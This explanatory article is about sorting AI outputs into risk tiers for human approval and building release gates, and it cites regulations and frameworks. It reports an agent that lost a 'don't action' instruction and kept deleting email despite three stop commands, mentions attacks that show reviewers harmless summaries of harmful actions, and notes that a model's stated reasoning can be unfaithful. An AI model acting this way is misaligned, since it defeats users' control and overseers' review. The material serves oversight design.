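# Sorting AI outputs by risk for human review, and blocking the release of high-consequence ones without approval

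## Background: what happens between an AI draft and its release

Tiered review is a way of deciding which AI-written work a person must check before its release. An organisation that uses AI to draft letters, reports, decisions or payment instructions can soon produce far more than its staff can read. Many organisations therefore sort the drafts by how much harm an error would do. They release the harmless ones automatically and require a named person to approve the rest. Some also build their systems to block the release of any draft that still needs approval.

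Requiring approval for high-consequence actions is older than AI. Banks, for example, have long asked for a second signature on large payments. AI speeds up drafting more than checking. A model can write a letter in seconds, but a person still needs several minutes to check it. More than 80% of financial firms have already adopted AI to some degree, and 52% are experimenting with agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as write text), according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

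An *output* is anything an AI system produces for use, such as a message, a document, a decision or an instruction to another system. *Release* is the moment when an output takes effect outside the system that drafted it, such as when someone sends the letter, files the return or pays the invoice. A *tier* is a group of outputs that get the same treatment before release because errors in them would do similar harm.

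A hypothetical bank uses AI to draft 10,000 customer messages a day. About 7,000 are routine answers about opening hours or how to replace a card. Another 2,500 concern a particular customer's account, such as why a fee appeared on a statement. The last 500 refuse someone credit, set out a hardship arrangement (easier payment terms for a customer who cannot keep up), or give the bank's final reply to a complaint. If a careful reading takes six minutes, reading every message would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 140 people working full time. Reading only the 500 would take 50 hours, which seven or eight people can manage. So the bank releases the routine answers automatically and puts the 500 in its top tier, where each message is held until someone approves it. Where the bank draws the lines between tiers, and what it does with the remaining 2,500, depends on how it grades consequences.

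### The route of one letter

In one of the 500 cases, a customer has asked for a higher credit-card limit, and the bank's credit team has turned the request down. The bank's software sends the AI model the customer's name and address, the decision and the reasons for it, and requests a letter. The bank could intervene at this point by not using the AI for such letters at all. OpenAI did something similar with Operator, a web-browsing agent launched in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company wanted the agent to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks outright, and it refused 94% of such tasks in a synthetic test set.

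The model returns a draft, which sits in a database and can still be deleted without affecting the customer. Software can compare the name, amount and date in the draft with the customer's record and hold the draft if they differ. The software also assigns the draft a risk tier. If it wrongly classifies a credit refusal as routine, the refusal will skip every human check that follows.

The letter is a top-tier output, so it joins a queue, and a reviewer opens it next to the customer's file. *Review* is this examination, in which the reviewer checks that the letter is for the right customer and gives the reason the credit team actually relied on. *Approval* is a recorded decision by an authorised person that this particular letter may go. One person often does both within a few minutes, and they are easy to confuse. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the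 state's policy on AI use, deliberately includes both a sufficient check and the approval of release in human review. But either can happen without the other, as when a trainee reviews a letter without any authority to approve it, or a manager with that authority approves forty letters without reading them.

The output then reaches the *release gate*, which releases it only if it meets the conditions for its tier. The credit refusal needs approval, while an answer about opening hours may need only the automated checks. Once the refusal letter is approved, the gate sends it to the email service or the printer. An email cannot be recalled after a few seconds, but a printed letter may stay in the mail room until the evening collection, which gives the bank a few more hours to stop it. After delivery, the bank can respond to a mistake only by writing again, apologising and perhaps paying compensation,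 and by then the customer may have acted on it.

### Approving, watching and auditing

The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to someone who must approve an AI output before its release or someone who only watches the system. With an approver, the system holds the output until that person acts, whereas with a watcher it goes ahead by default, so the watcher has to notice an error in time to stop it and may only find out after the release. OpenAI's Operator agent used both arrangements. OpenAI trained it to ask the user for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. On certain websites, including email services, OpenAI added a "watch mode" that paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode could detect that someone had the page open, but not that they had read the message.

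Audits come later still. The State of Oregon suggests keeping a log of who reviewed what, where the use warrants it, and having a further process for checking that log. An audit might reveal that one reviewer approves everything, or that one template keeps producing wrong figures. The bank could then correct future letters, but the audit wouldn't help a customer who already had a wrong one. For repetitive work, such as using AI to read text from scanned documents, the state accepts that checking a sample may be enough. Sampling would suit the bank's 7,000 routine answers, but it would leave most of the customers among the 500 unprotected.

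### Four ways to require a review

Once the bank has decided that a person must approve every credit refusal, it has to put that rule into practice. It can write a policy for staff, put an instruction in the model's prompt, add a confirmation button, or build the system so that it cannot send a refusal without approval.

A staff policy is the least burdensome control. The State of Oregon's policy requires each use of AI to have clear rules for what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Even in a low-risk case, the reviewer verifies the names, dates, amounts and citations that would cause harm if wrong, and should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". The state asks for more detailed safeguards in uses that it flags as higher-risk. In many other cases, it treats sending or signing off a document as the human control and requires no new logging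 system. This adds little work, but it makes a considered approval look the same as a habitual click on "send". A staff policy also doesn't stop an unreviewed letter from going out if one busy employee skips a step.

If only an instruction in the prompt (the text that tells the model what to do) holds a letter back for review, the letter goes out unreviewed when the model loses, misreads or disregards that instruction. Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director at Meta working on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Yue had connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In Yue's account, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox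 was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and the instruction was lost. The agent began clearing the old mail. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., Yue typed three commands telling it to stop, but it carried on. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case as *Incident 1542*.

Yue's safeguard and stop commands had the same weakness, because both were text that the model might or might not act on. The safeguard worked in a trial on a small inbox but failed on a large one, and a bank that sends 10,000 messages a day would be relying on it at high volume.

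Some products build the pause for approval into the software as a confirmation button. Work, an agent from the French company Mistral AI, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*. A letter can still go out unreviewed if the question never appears, or if the person at the screen clicks "yes" from habit. In OpenAI's agent Operator, the model had to recognise that an action called for confirmation. OpenAI first ran the agent without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. Five of them were irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut this risk by about 90%. On a further test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Operator was an early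 agent and its figures are nearly two years old, but at the same rate, some 40 of the bank's 500 daily letters would go out without anyone being asked.

The bank can also remove the model's ability to send letters and give it only to the release gate. An unreviewed letter can then go out only if somebody builds the gate wrongly, switches it off, leaves another route to the outside open, or approves the letter without reading it. Ably's *Guide*, a tutorial from a company that sells messaging infrastructure, contains a small version of this design. The model calls a tool, such as one that sends email. The tool's code publishes a request for approval, waits for a reply, checks from the approver's login token that they hold the required role, and only then acts. This check doesn't depend on an instruction in the model's context, so the kind of compaction that undid Yue's instruction would not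 affect it.

The payments company Stripe sells businesses a similar control over their own staff. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains that a business can set a rule that sends a sensitive action to designated reviewers or blocks it outright. The business can deactivate the rule at any time from a settings page, so the protection depends on how well access to that page is controlled.

A staff policy and a prompt are *instruction-level controls*, which work only if the people or the model follow them. The gate is a *structural control*, which permissions, code or hardware outside the model enforce regardless of what the model or the user does. A confirmation button is a structural control only if separate code, rather than the model, decides when to show it. Even a perfect gate ensures only that someone approved the output, not that the reviewer caught any errors in it.

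### How often errors get out

More than six in ten financial professionals believe that an AI-generated error has reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, according to *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026), published by the trade site InvestmentNews. The figure comes from Macabacus, a company whose software helps finance teams produce and check models and presentations. The title of its announcement, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (Macabacus, 2026), overstates the finding, because the 62% includes errors that reached only an "internal decision-maker". That might well include cases where a managing director spotted a wrong figure in a junior colleague's draft, which would mean that review caught the error.

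The announcement gives neither the survey question nor the number of respondents. Macabacus refers to a survey of its "75,000 users", which is the size of its whole customer base, and to conversations with hundreds of clients and prospects. It reports that 46% said an error had "probably" slipped into a deliverable without anyone catching it. Randall takes this as 46% of the 62%, or about 29% of all respondents, but the announcement reads more naturally as 46% of all respondents. Another 38% were confident that no error had got out. Since 38% and 62% add up to 100%, the 62% seems to include everyone who was not confident. If the 46% is a share of all respondents, only 16% reported anything firmer than "probably".

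Macabacus also has a commercial interest in the answer. The survey is fair evidence that many people in finance do not trust their firms to catch AI mistakes, but it is a poor guide to how many mistakes get out. Its results on working practice are perhaps more useful. Of those surveyed, 87% use AI daily or weekly for financial models and client presentations, but only 23% have what Macabacus calls comprehensive guardrails, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand compliance and review workflows. Among analysts and associates, who often do the drafting, 43% said AI had made them more confident in the work, compared with 29% of the senior staff who review it.

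In May 2026, Workiva, which sells reporting software, surveyed more than 2,000 finance, legal, risk and sustainability professionals. According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 26% of the executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached investors, other outsiders or the board. This figure is self-reported, but audit findings are stronger evidence of errors than suspicions are. In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI outputs that appear in annual reports without human review.

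Errors discovered after release can be expensive. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the price of a $440,000 report to the Australian government, after admitting that it had used generative AI to help produce it. According to a note Deloitte added to the report, quoted by Willison (2025), a version of 26 September replaced the one of 4 July to correct errors in citations and the reference list. Presumably someone had signed off the July version. *AI content review is crucial*, published in AB magazine by the accountancy body ACCA, similarly offers the plausible conjecture that published AI errors generally did go through a review, but one too vague to find them.

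Private individuals now face the same choices as the bank. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots are agents that keep working between conversations and can send email and make purchases if the user connects the necessary accounts. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month; until then a personal Dot had required a $100 plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. An employer may therefore acquire agents that can send email just because no administrator opted out.

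OpenAI combines several of the methods above in its Dots AI agents. In the United States, subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules that users can set and a separate check before Dots act. Users choose which other actions a Dot may take on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The same person therefore sets the tiers, reviews the drafts and approves them, whereas a bank can give these jobs to different people.

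## How organisations grade outputs by consequence

The hypothetical bank sorted its messages by the harm a mistake in each would do. Organisations that have published their schemes use much the same test, but some apply it to a whole system, some to a type of action and some to a single message. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), bases risk on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The grade then determines the amount of checking. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) asks for formal, "fail-safe" oversight where automated processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter methods where the risk is lower.

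### Six criteria

Severity is the size of the harm if the output is wrong. A wrong opening time sends a customer on a wasted trip, while a wrong figure in a hardship arrangement can leave someone short of rent. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. Severity includes more than financial loss. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they automate a decision, also covers rights, health and lasting damage to ecosystems.

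An act can be irreversible even when its effect is easy to put right. The bank cannot unsend an email with the wrong opening hours, but a second email an hour later repairs nearly all the damage. If the bank mistakenly tells a customer that it has approved a mortgage, and the customer signs for a house, a second email repairs very little. IMDA mainly considers whether the act can be undone. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, for example, but it can't take back an email to an outsider. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the questionnaire supports, grades the effect instead, from "reversible and brief" impacts at level I to "irreversible and perpetual" ones at level IV.

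Sending a message to more people multiplies the harm from an error without adding to the work of checking. Suppose the bank writes to 200,000 customers about a change in fees and gets the date wrong, which costs 50 cents per customer in phone calls and corrections. The mistake costs $100,000, even though nobody suffers much, and one person could have prevented it with a six-minute reading. Errors in templates multiply in the same way because they recur in every letter that uses the template.

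An output has legal effect if it changes what someone may claim or must do. For example, a bank's final reply to a complaint may start the period in which the customer can take the complaint to an ombudsman, while an acknowledgement of the complaint usually changes nothing. Canada's directive applies to decisions that affect "legal rights, privileges or interests". An organisation cannot grade some categories of this kind itself, because the law already reserves them for a person.

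The same message can also harm some readers more than others. A reminder about a missed payment is a nuisance to most customers but may badly upset one who told the bank last week about a death in the family. Canada's questionnaire covers the vulnerability criterion with questions about whether a project serves equity-denied groups or affects people with disabilities. Vulnerability is hard to grade from the letter alone, because the relevant fact is in the customer's file.

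An error does less harm if someone is likely to catch it before anyone relies on it. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft EU guidelines, lists tools that may fall outside the EU's high-risk class for roughly this reason. They include summaries of medical reports for a case handler to review, and speech-to-text notes of a conversation that the case handler attended and can check. But a case handler who can check an output may not do so, and one who reads the summary instead of the report will catch few errors. A later check makes less difference in Canada. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive still covers a system that merely assists an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision.

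### Grading a tool, an action or a single message

Canada's questionnaire grades a whole use case. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and a project's percentage score places it in one of four levels. The level determines, among other things, how far a person must be involved. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. In an earlier version, systems at levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at levels III and IV.

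The boundary between levels II and III therefore mattered a lot, and the scoring is fairly lenient around it. A project that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets 15% off its risk score. One with 90 risk points would drop from 53% to 45%, and so from level III to level II. Under the instructions, departments also pick the lowest-scoring answer whenever they don't know the right one. Missing information therefore lowers the grade, which makes *under-tiering*, the placing of an output in a lower tier than its consequences warrant, more likely. A cautious scheme would give an unknown a high score until the department found the right answer.

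A tool can be graded accurately and still occasionally produce an output that belongs in a higher tier. IMDA uses an agent that schedules meetings as its example of easily reversible work, but elsewhere warns that a medical appointment on the wrong date may affect a patient's health. The same software could schedule both. At the bank, an assistant that answers questions about opening hours would earn the lowest grade in almost any scheme. But suppose a customer asks when the branch opens on Friday, and mentions that they have lost their job and can't make that day's payment. If the assistant replies that paying late is fine, it has in effect granted a hardship arrangement. That reply belongs in the top tier, but nobody reads this assistant's messages.

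Grading by type of action is easier to automate, because software can identify with certainty whether the next action is reading a file or sending an email. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without asking by default but needs approval before it changes a file, runs a command or makes a network request. Permission to edit lasts for the rest of the session, and permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. Lasting approvals are tolerable for a programmer who repeats the same harmless command all day, but they would be useless for credit refusals, where approving one letter is no reason to approve the next. "Send an email" is also far too broad a type for a bank, since it covers both telling a customer the opening hours and refusing them credit.

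The remaining method is to grade each output on its own. Google's *Computer use* describes a safety system that can label every action its model proposes as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. Tencent adds a similar check on top of its action types. If a command resembles one that the developer has already approved but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. This method is the most precise, but it requires examining every output. If people did this, the bank would be back to 1,000 hours of reading a day, so software has to do it, and software makes errors too. A sensible compromise is to let the use case and the type of action set a minimum tier, and to let the content of a particular message raise the tier but never lower it.

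### The AWS and Singapore schemes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes design advice for customers who build AI agents. Its page *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. *Autonomous* actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent carries them out on its own. *Notify* actions are medium-risk, and the agent proceeds while an operator is notified. *Approve* actions are high-risk or irreversible, and the agent must wait for a person's explicit approval.

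In the notify tier, the operator watches actions without approving them, so it suits actions that someone can still undo. If the bank used this tier for the 2,500 letters about particular accounts, it could hold each email for half an hour after sending the notice, to give an employee time to stop a wrong one.

AWS puts an action in the top tier if it is either high-risk or irreversible. Canada adds up points instead, so a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. Questions about impact account for at most 52 of the 169 points, and questions about data for 55. A system with the worst possible answers on every impact question and on the type of decision (another 8 points) would reach only 36% if it scored nothing elsewhere, which is level II, "moderate impact". No real project would score nothing elsewhere, but the example shows how adding points can understate a grave harm.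 AWS's method is better for deciding what a person must approve.

It does have a price. If every sent email counts as irreversible, every email needs approval, and the tiers collapse into one. Singapore's framework raises exactly this difficulty. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, having drawn on feedback from more than 60 companies. It suggests four kinds of point at which an organisation might require approval:

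- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may trigger liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or "sending communications";
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

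IMDA's "sending communications" is more workable if it means deciding, before each message is sent, whether a person should review it, based on its content and recipient. A strict reading would put all 10,000 of the bank's daily messages in the approval queue, which IMDA is very unlikely to intend. IMDA says that approval points "can include" the items on its list, and acknowledges in its summary that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

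AWS's tiers have no equivalent of IMDA's category of unusual behaviour. A $90 refund may be harmless but still worth reviewing if the agent has never paid out more than $15. IMDA also separates the factors that make a failure worse (access to sensitive data and the power to change records) from those that make it more likely (complex tasks, freedom to choose the steps and exposure to untrusted web pages). AWS's page combines the two as "risk", which is simpler but less helpful to an organisation deciding whether to limit what an agent can do or improve how well it does it.

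### Where published lists draw the top line

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, replaced its IT help-desk system with an AI agent and sorted the tickets into three tiers, which it let IMDA publish. It placed each type of ticket according to how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, including password resets and status inquiries, directly with the person who raised them. No engineer checks these first, but a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. Another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, need an engineer's approval before the agent applies its fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. The third criterion concerns how hard an output is to check, not how much harm an error would do, so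 it should never be a reason to put a high-consequence output in the automatic tier. If such an output is hard to review, a person should handle it from the start, as happens at Dayos.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a browser or a desktop, also has a category of actions for which approval is not enough. The user must take over for the final step of changing a password and for getting past a browser's security warning. The agent should ask immediately before it deletes data, confirms a financial transaction, takes a medical-care action or sends anything that represents the user to a third party. Clear permission in the original request is enough for uploading a file or logging in to a site that the user named. OpenAI wrote this list for its GPT-5 models. In its guide for the newer and much stronger GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still wants users in control of purchases,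 data transmission and changes that are hard to reverse.

Dayos therefore automates password resets, while OpenAI wants a person to finish every password change. Both may be right, because a help desk issues a new password to an employee who has asked for one, whereas a browser agent would have to handle the password itself, on a page that an attacker may have tampered with. A firm that copied either list without checking what its own system does could easily misjudge the risk of a password change.

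Newsrooms set their threshold for human oversight at publication. In advice that Columbia Journalism Review collected from several newsrooms and experts, Laura Zelenko, who heads editorial standards at Bloomberg News, says a core principle is that "nothing gets published without human oversight". This puts everything a newsroom publishes in one tier, although "oversight" is a looser word than approval. *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from the American journalism institute Poynter, makes an exception for chatbots. Their replies may go out without prior review if the newsroom builds in safeguards, uses verified material and monitors the tool regularly. Yet an earlier Poynter template ranked audience-facing uses as the greatest risk to a newsroom's reputation, and a chatbot that talks to readers is one of them. Poynter probably made the exception for convenience,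 because readers won't wait for an editor to check each reply, and not because the risk is lower. A newsroom that adopts it might at least keep the chatbot off subjects such as elections and medical advice.

| Scheme | What it grades | What can go ahead without case-by-case approval | Where the top line falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayos | Types of IT ticket | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent may not touch security changes, permissions or production systems |
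| OpenAI | Types of action | Logins, uploads and file moves that the user allowed in advance | The user takes over for password changes and security warnings |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, before June 2025 | Whole systems | Decisions at levels I and II | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV |
| Bloomberg News | Publication | Research, data analysis and other internal work | Everything published needs human oversight |

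### When a review pays for itself

These lists rest on judgement, and none of the organisations has published a calculation behind its tiers. A simple one is available. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains a harmful error, *d* the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the average loss from an error that gets out, and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss on each output is *p* × *L*. With review, only the errors that the reviewer misses get out, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the organisation also pays *c*. Review is therefore the cheaper course when

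*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The figures below are invented for the bank and assume that a reviewer catches 60% of errors (*d* = 0.6). Later evidence on human reviewers bears on whether that is too high. The cost of each review is six minutes of the reviewer's time, at $25 an hour for a junior clerk, $50 for an experienced account handler and $150 for a compliance lawyer.

| Messages | *p* | *L* | *c* | Loss avoided per review | Net result per review |
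|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | $20 | $2.50 | $0.12 | −$2.38 |
| Account-specific | 2% | $400 | $5 | $4.80 | −$0.20 |
| High-consequence | 3% | $25,000 | $15 | $450 | +$435 |

Reading all 7,000 routine messages would cost $17,500 a day and avoid losses of $840. For the highest-consequence outputs, a review would break even if the reviewer caught only one error in fifty. No plausible correction to these figures would change whether either group is worth reviewing, so the bank does not need to measure them precisely.

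In the middle tier, by contrast, reviewing an account letter costs $5 and saves $4.80, so almost any adjustment reverses the result. The saving rises to $5.04 if the error rate is 2.1% instead of 2%, and to $5.20 if reviewers catch 65% of errors. A better screen layout that cuts thirty seconds from each review would also reverse the result, by bringing the cost below $4.60. Nobody knows an error rate to a tenth of a percentage point, and each new version of the model changes it. The bank therefore can't tell whether reviewing the 2,500 letters would lose $500 a day or produce a small gain.

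The better course is to split the tier. Suppose that 500 of the 2,500 letters concern disputed charges, where an error costs $1,500 on average, and that an error in the other 2,000 costs $125. The average across all the letters is still $400, so under the rule the bank still wouldn't review the tier as a whole. But for letters about disputed charges alone, the expected benefit of review is $18 per letter, against a cost of $5. Reviewing those 500 and releasing the rest automatically would leave the bank $6,500 a day better off.

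Rare, extreme losses are harder to deal with because the bank may never have seen one. Nearly every error in a routine message might cost $10, while one in 10,000 costs $10 million, for example because the message discloses other customers' data and a lawsuit follows. The true average loss per error would then be about $1,010, and reviewing a routine message would save $6.06, more than twice the cost of the review. At 70 errors a day, a month's trial would produce about 2,100 errors, with about an 81% chance that none was the expensive kind. The bank would then record an average loss of $10 and conclude with some confidence that review was a waste of money. Because past losses are a poor guide, the bank has to ask what the worst plausible message from each tool would be. A narrow automated check for other people's account numbers would probably do more good than having people read 7,000 messages.

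The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the bank includes only what it would itself pay for a wrongly explained refusal, say $800 in compensation and staff time, the top-tier review saves $14.40 and no longer covers its $15 cost, even though the customer's loss is unchanged. An organisation that leaves out the harm to other people can use this formula to justify almost any amount of automatic release, which is one reason legislators do not leave every category to it.

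### Should review follow the model's confidence?

A rival view, which has support in industry, holds that people should check the outputs the model is unsure about, whatever their subject. AWS advises that, after automatic filters have removed policy violations, the human queue should contain "the genuinely ambiguous cases". This seems inconsistent with its own approve tier, which covers high-risk actions whether or not they are ambiguous. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, note Microsoft's argument that only "higher-impact or uncertain actions" should go to a reviewer. They also note that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify the weakness of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests begin to approve them without looking. If confidence scores can shorten the queue, they may improve the remaining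 reviews.

Researchers on *selective prediction* study systems that answer when they are confident and pass the case on when they are not. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow set out the best policy for a pattern-recognition machine, which is to accept its answer if the probability of error is below a threshold and otherwise reject the case. The threshold depends on the loss from a rejection compared with the loss from an error. In the bank's terms, a person should review an output when its own probability of error exceeds *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*), which is the break-even rule rearranged.

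Chow's rule therefore accounts for consequence through the threshold. With the figures above, a routine message needs review only if its chance of being wrong exceeds about 21%. The threshold is about 2% for an account letter and 0.1% for a credit refusal. To let a refusal go out unread, the bank would need the model's confidence to be above 99.9% and good reason to believe that figure.

Confidence scores look most useful in the middle tier. Among 2,500 account letters with an error rate of 2%, about 50 are wrong. Suppose the 500 letters with the lowest confidence scores contain 40 of those errors. Reviewing one of these 500 costs $5 and prevents an average loss of $19.20, while reviewing one of the others costs the same and prevents only $1.20. An equally accurate score works badly in the top tier. If the 100 least certain refusals contain 12 of the day's 15 errors, the other 400 contain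 three. Skipping those 400 reviews would save $6,000 in lawyers' time and add $45,000 in expected losses.

All of this assumes that the model is *well calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the answers to which it gives a 90% chance of being right are right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was close to this on multiple-choice exam questions, but that the further training that turned it into a usable assistant made its calibration noticeably worse. These results may not hold for current models, which are several generations newer, or for longer outputs such as a letter with a dozen facts in it. More recent evidence from use is mildly encouraging. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that agents stop to check with the user more often as tasks become more complex, so agents seem to detect difficulty. Bengio and colleagues also cite research showing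 that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so its account of its own certainty may also be unreliable.

Better calibration would still leave the errors that matter most to the bank. If the credit team's system passes on the wrong reason for a refusal, the model will repeat it in a clear letter, and nothing in the data will lower the model's confidence, because the letter matches the data. Something similar happened at Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires. According to IMDA, the agent tended to give inaccurate answers when its files held several versions of a document, some of them expired. One of the company's automatic checks scored how faithful an answer was to the evidence the agent had retrieved, so an answer copied accurately from an expired policy would score well. The company dealt with the problem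 by organising its sources so that the agent received only current documents.

An attacker can deliberately cause a model to make confident errors. Bengio and colleagues describe work on traps for agents at Google DeepMind, where researchers anticipate attacks that show a human reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A message that an attacker has made to look ordinary is unlikely to get a low confidence score, so if only low-confidence outputs went to review, a person would probably not see it.

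For the top tier, then, organisations should use confidence scores to add scrutiny but not to remove it. IMDA suggests showing the approver a confidence score with the request. This is reasonable, though a high score may encourage the approver to approve too quickly. Bengio and colleagues go further and would let organisations relax approval as an agent proves reliable. The break-even rule indicates how much evidence that would take. To be 95% sure that a class of letters has an error rate below 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 in a row with no errors. Since its reviewers miss four errors in ten, it would need about 5,000 in a row in which they found none, which is ten days' worth of top-tier letters. It would have to start again whenever the model changed.

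## Outputs that law or regulation reserves for human approval

The break-even rule lets the bank choose which outputs go in its top tier, but a legislator or regulator has already made that choice for some outputs, and an organisation cannot opt out by showing that its model rarely makes mistakes. Some of these laws require a person to approve each output before release, so a release gate has to hold every one until it is approved. Others require only that people supervise the system, through written procedures, training, logs and the power to step in, and allow individual outputs to go out unread. A firm that mistakes a duty of oversight for a duty of approval wastes its reviewers' time, but if it makes the opposite mistake, it breaks the law each time it releases an output without approval.

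### US brokerage: more than 25 readers

American brokerage firms regulate themselves through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. FINRA's Rule 2210 covers what firms write to the public, and it sorted messages by audience long before chatbots existed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes three classes. A *retail communication* reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days, and *correspondence* reaches 25 or fewer in that time. An *institutional communication* goes only to institutional investors, such as banks and insurers.

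Only retail communications need individual approval. A registered principal, meaning a supervisor who has passed one of FINRA's qualifying examinations, must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The principal must also hold the right qualification. For example, according to FINRA's published answers on the rule, someone qualified only for mutual funds and variable contracts cannot approve a retail communication about a business development company, a fund that invests in smaller businesses. The firm must keep a copy of the communication and record the dates of its use, the principal's name and the date of approval. For correspondence, the firm needs written review procedures, staff training and follow-up checks, but it does not have to review every message before sending it.

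Counting readers is crude, because a letter that persuades one retired customer to put all their savings into a risky fund is still correspondence, however much harm it does. But software can do the counting, and the rule partly compensates with an exception based on content. A retail communication that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services needs no prior approval, so a firm can publish a commentary on the day's markets or a factual explanation of retirement accounts without it. Most notices telling members of a workplace retirement plan that one fund will replace another also qualify, but a notice usually loses the exemption if the firm adds a headline promoting the new fund. An AI model that tends to end on an upbeat sentence could therefore cause a notice to need prior approval.

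In May 2024, FINRA said that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three classes, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them. A reply written for one customer would normally be correspondence, which the chatbot may send without a principal's approval if the firm has proper procedures. If the chatbot makes the same pitch for a fund to 26 retail customers within 30 days, the firm has probably issued an unapproved retail communication. FINRA's answer does not settle how similar two replies must be to count as one communication, and this matters because a model rewords its pitch for every reader. Approval must also come before first use, but when the chatbot sends the first copy, the firm cannot know whether 25 more retail customers will receive the pitch within 30 days. A cautious firm would have a principal approve in advance the promotional passages that the chatbot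 may use, and would hold any reply that promotes something in other words.

### The proposal to let firms choose

On 9 July 2026 FINRA proposed to end the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Under *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), each firm would write its own procedures to determine which categories still need that approval. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors first. A firm that did not review everything in advance would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training and check that staff followed them. It would also have to keep evidence that it had carried out the procedures and give this to FINRA on request. The firm would therefore have to prove that its system of supervision works, rather than who approved a particular message.

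The notice lists eight factors for firms to consider. Several resemble the criteria in voluntary tier schemes, such as the product's complexity and whether the message makes a recommendation or includes performance figures. Others concern the people involved, including the qualifications of whoever prepared the message and the firm's history of problems with similar messages. The number of readers is not a separate factor, though firms might consider it under "medium and distribution method".

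FINRA gives two main reasons for the change as it affects AI. First, firms find the current duty hard to apply to AI-generated messages, because it depends on how widely a message is distributed and whether it promotes anything, and AI can produce such messages quickly and in large numbers. Second, some firms and others told FINRA that mandatory approval by a principal does not fit with using AI to supervise, review or approve communications.

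The notice also contains unusually good data on what approvers miss. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff examined 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use, and found 10% noncompliant. Of another 4,501 that firms had to file before use, 24% were noncompliant. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so if firms followed that rule, a principal had approved every noncompliant communication, including roughly 17,000 that had already reached the public. Some of the failures were only technical, and the figures don't show how many worse messages principals stopped.

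Firms in their first year did far worse than the rest, with 69% of their filings (889 of 1,295) noncompliant. They account for about four-fifths of all the failures among communications filed before use. This supports FINRA's view that risk varies widely and that a firm's record is worth considering. It also suggests that new firms are the least suited to decide for themselves what needs approval. FINRA would keep a separate requirement that, for a year, new firms file their widely distributed communications at least ten days before use. That year would now begin with the firm's first filing, because many new firms file nothing for months.

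### The case for and against

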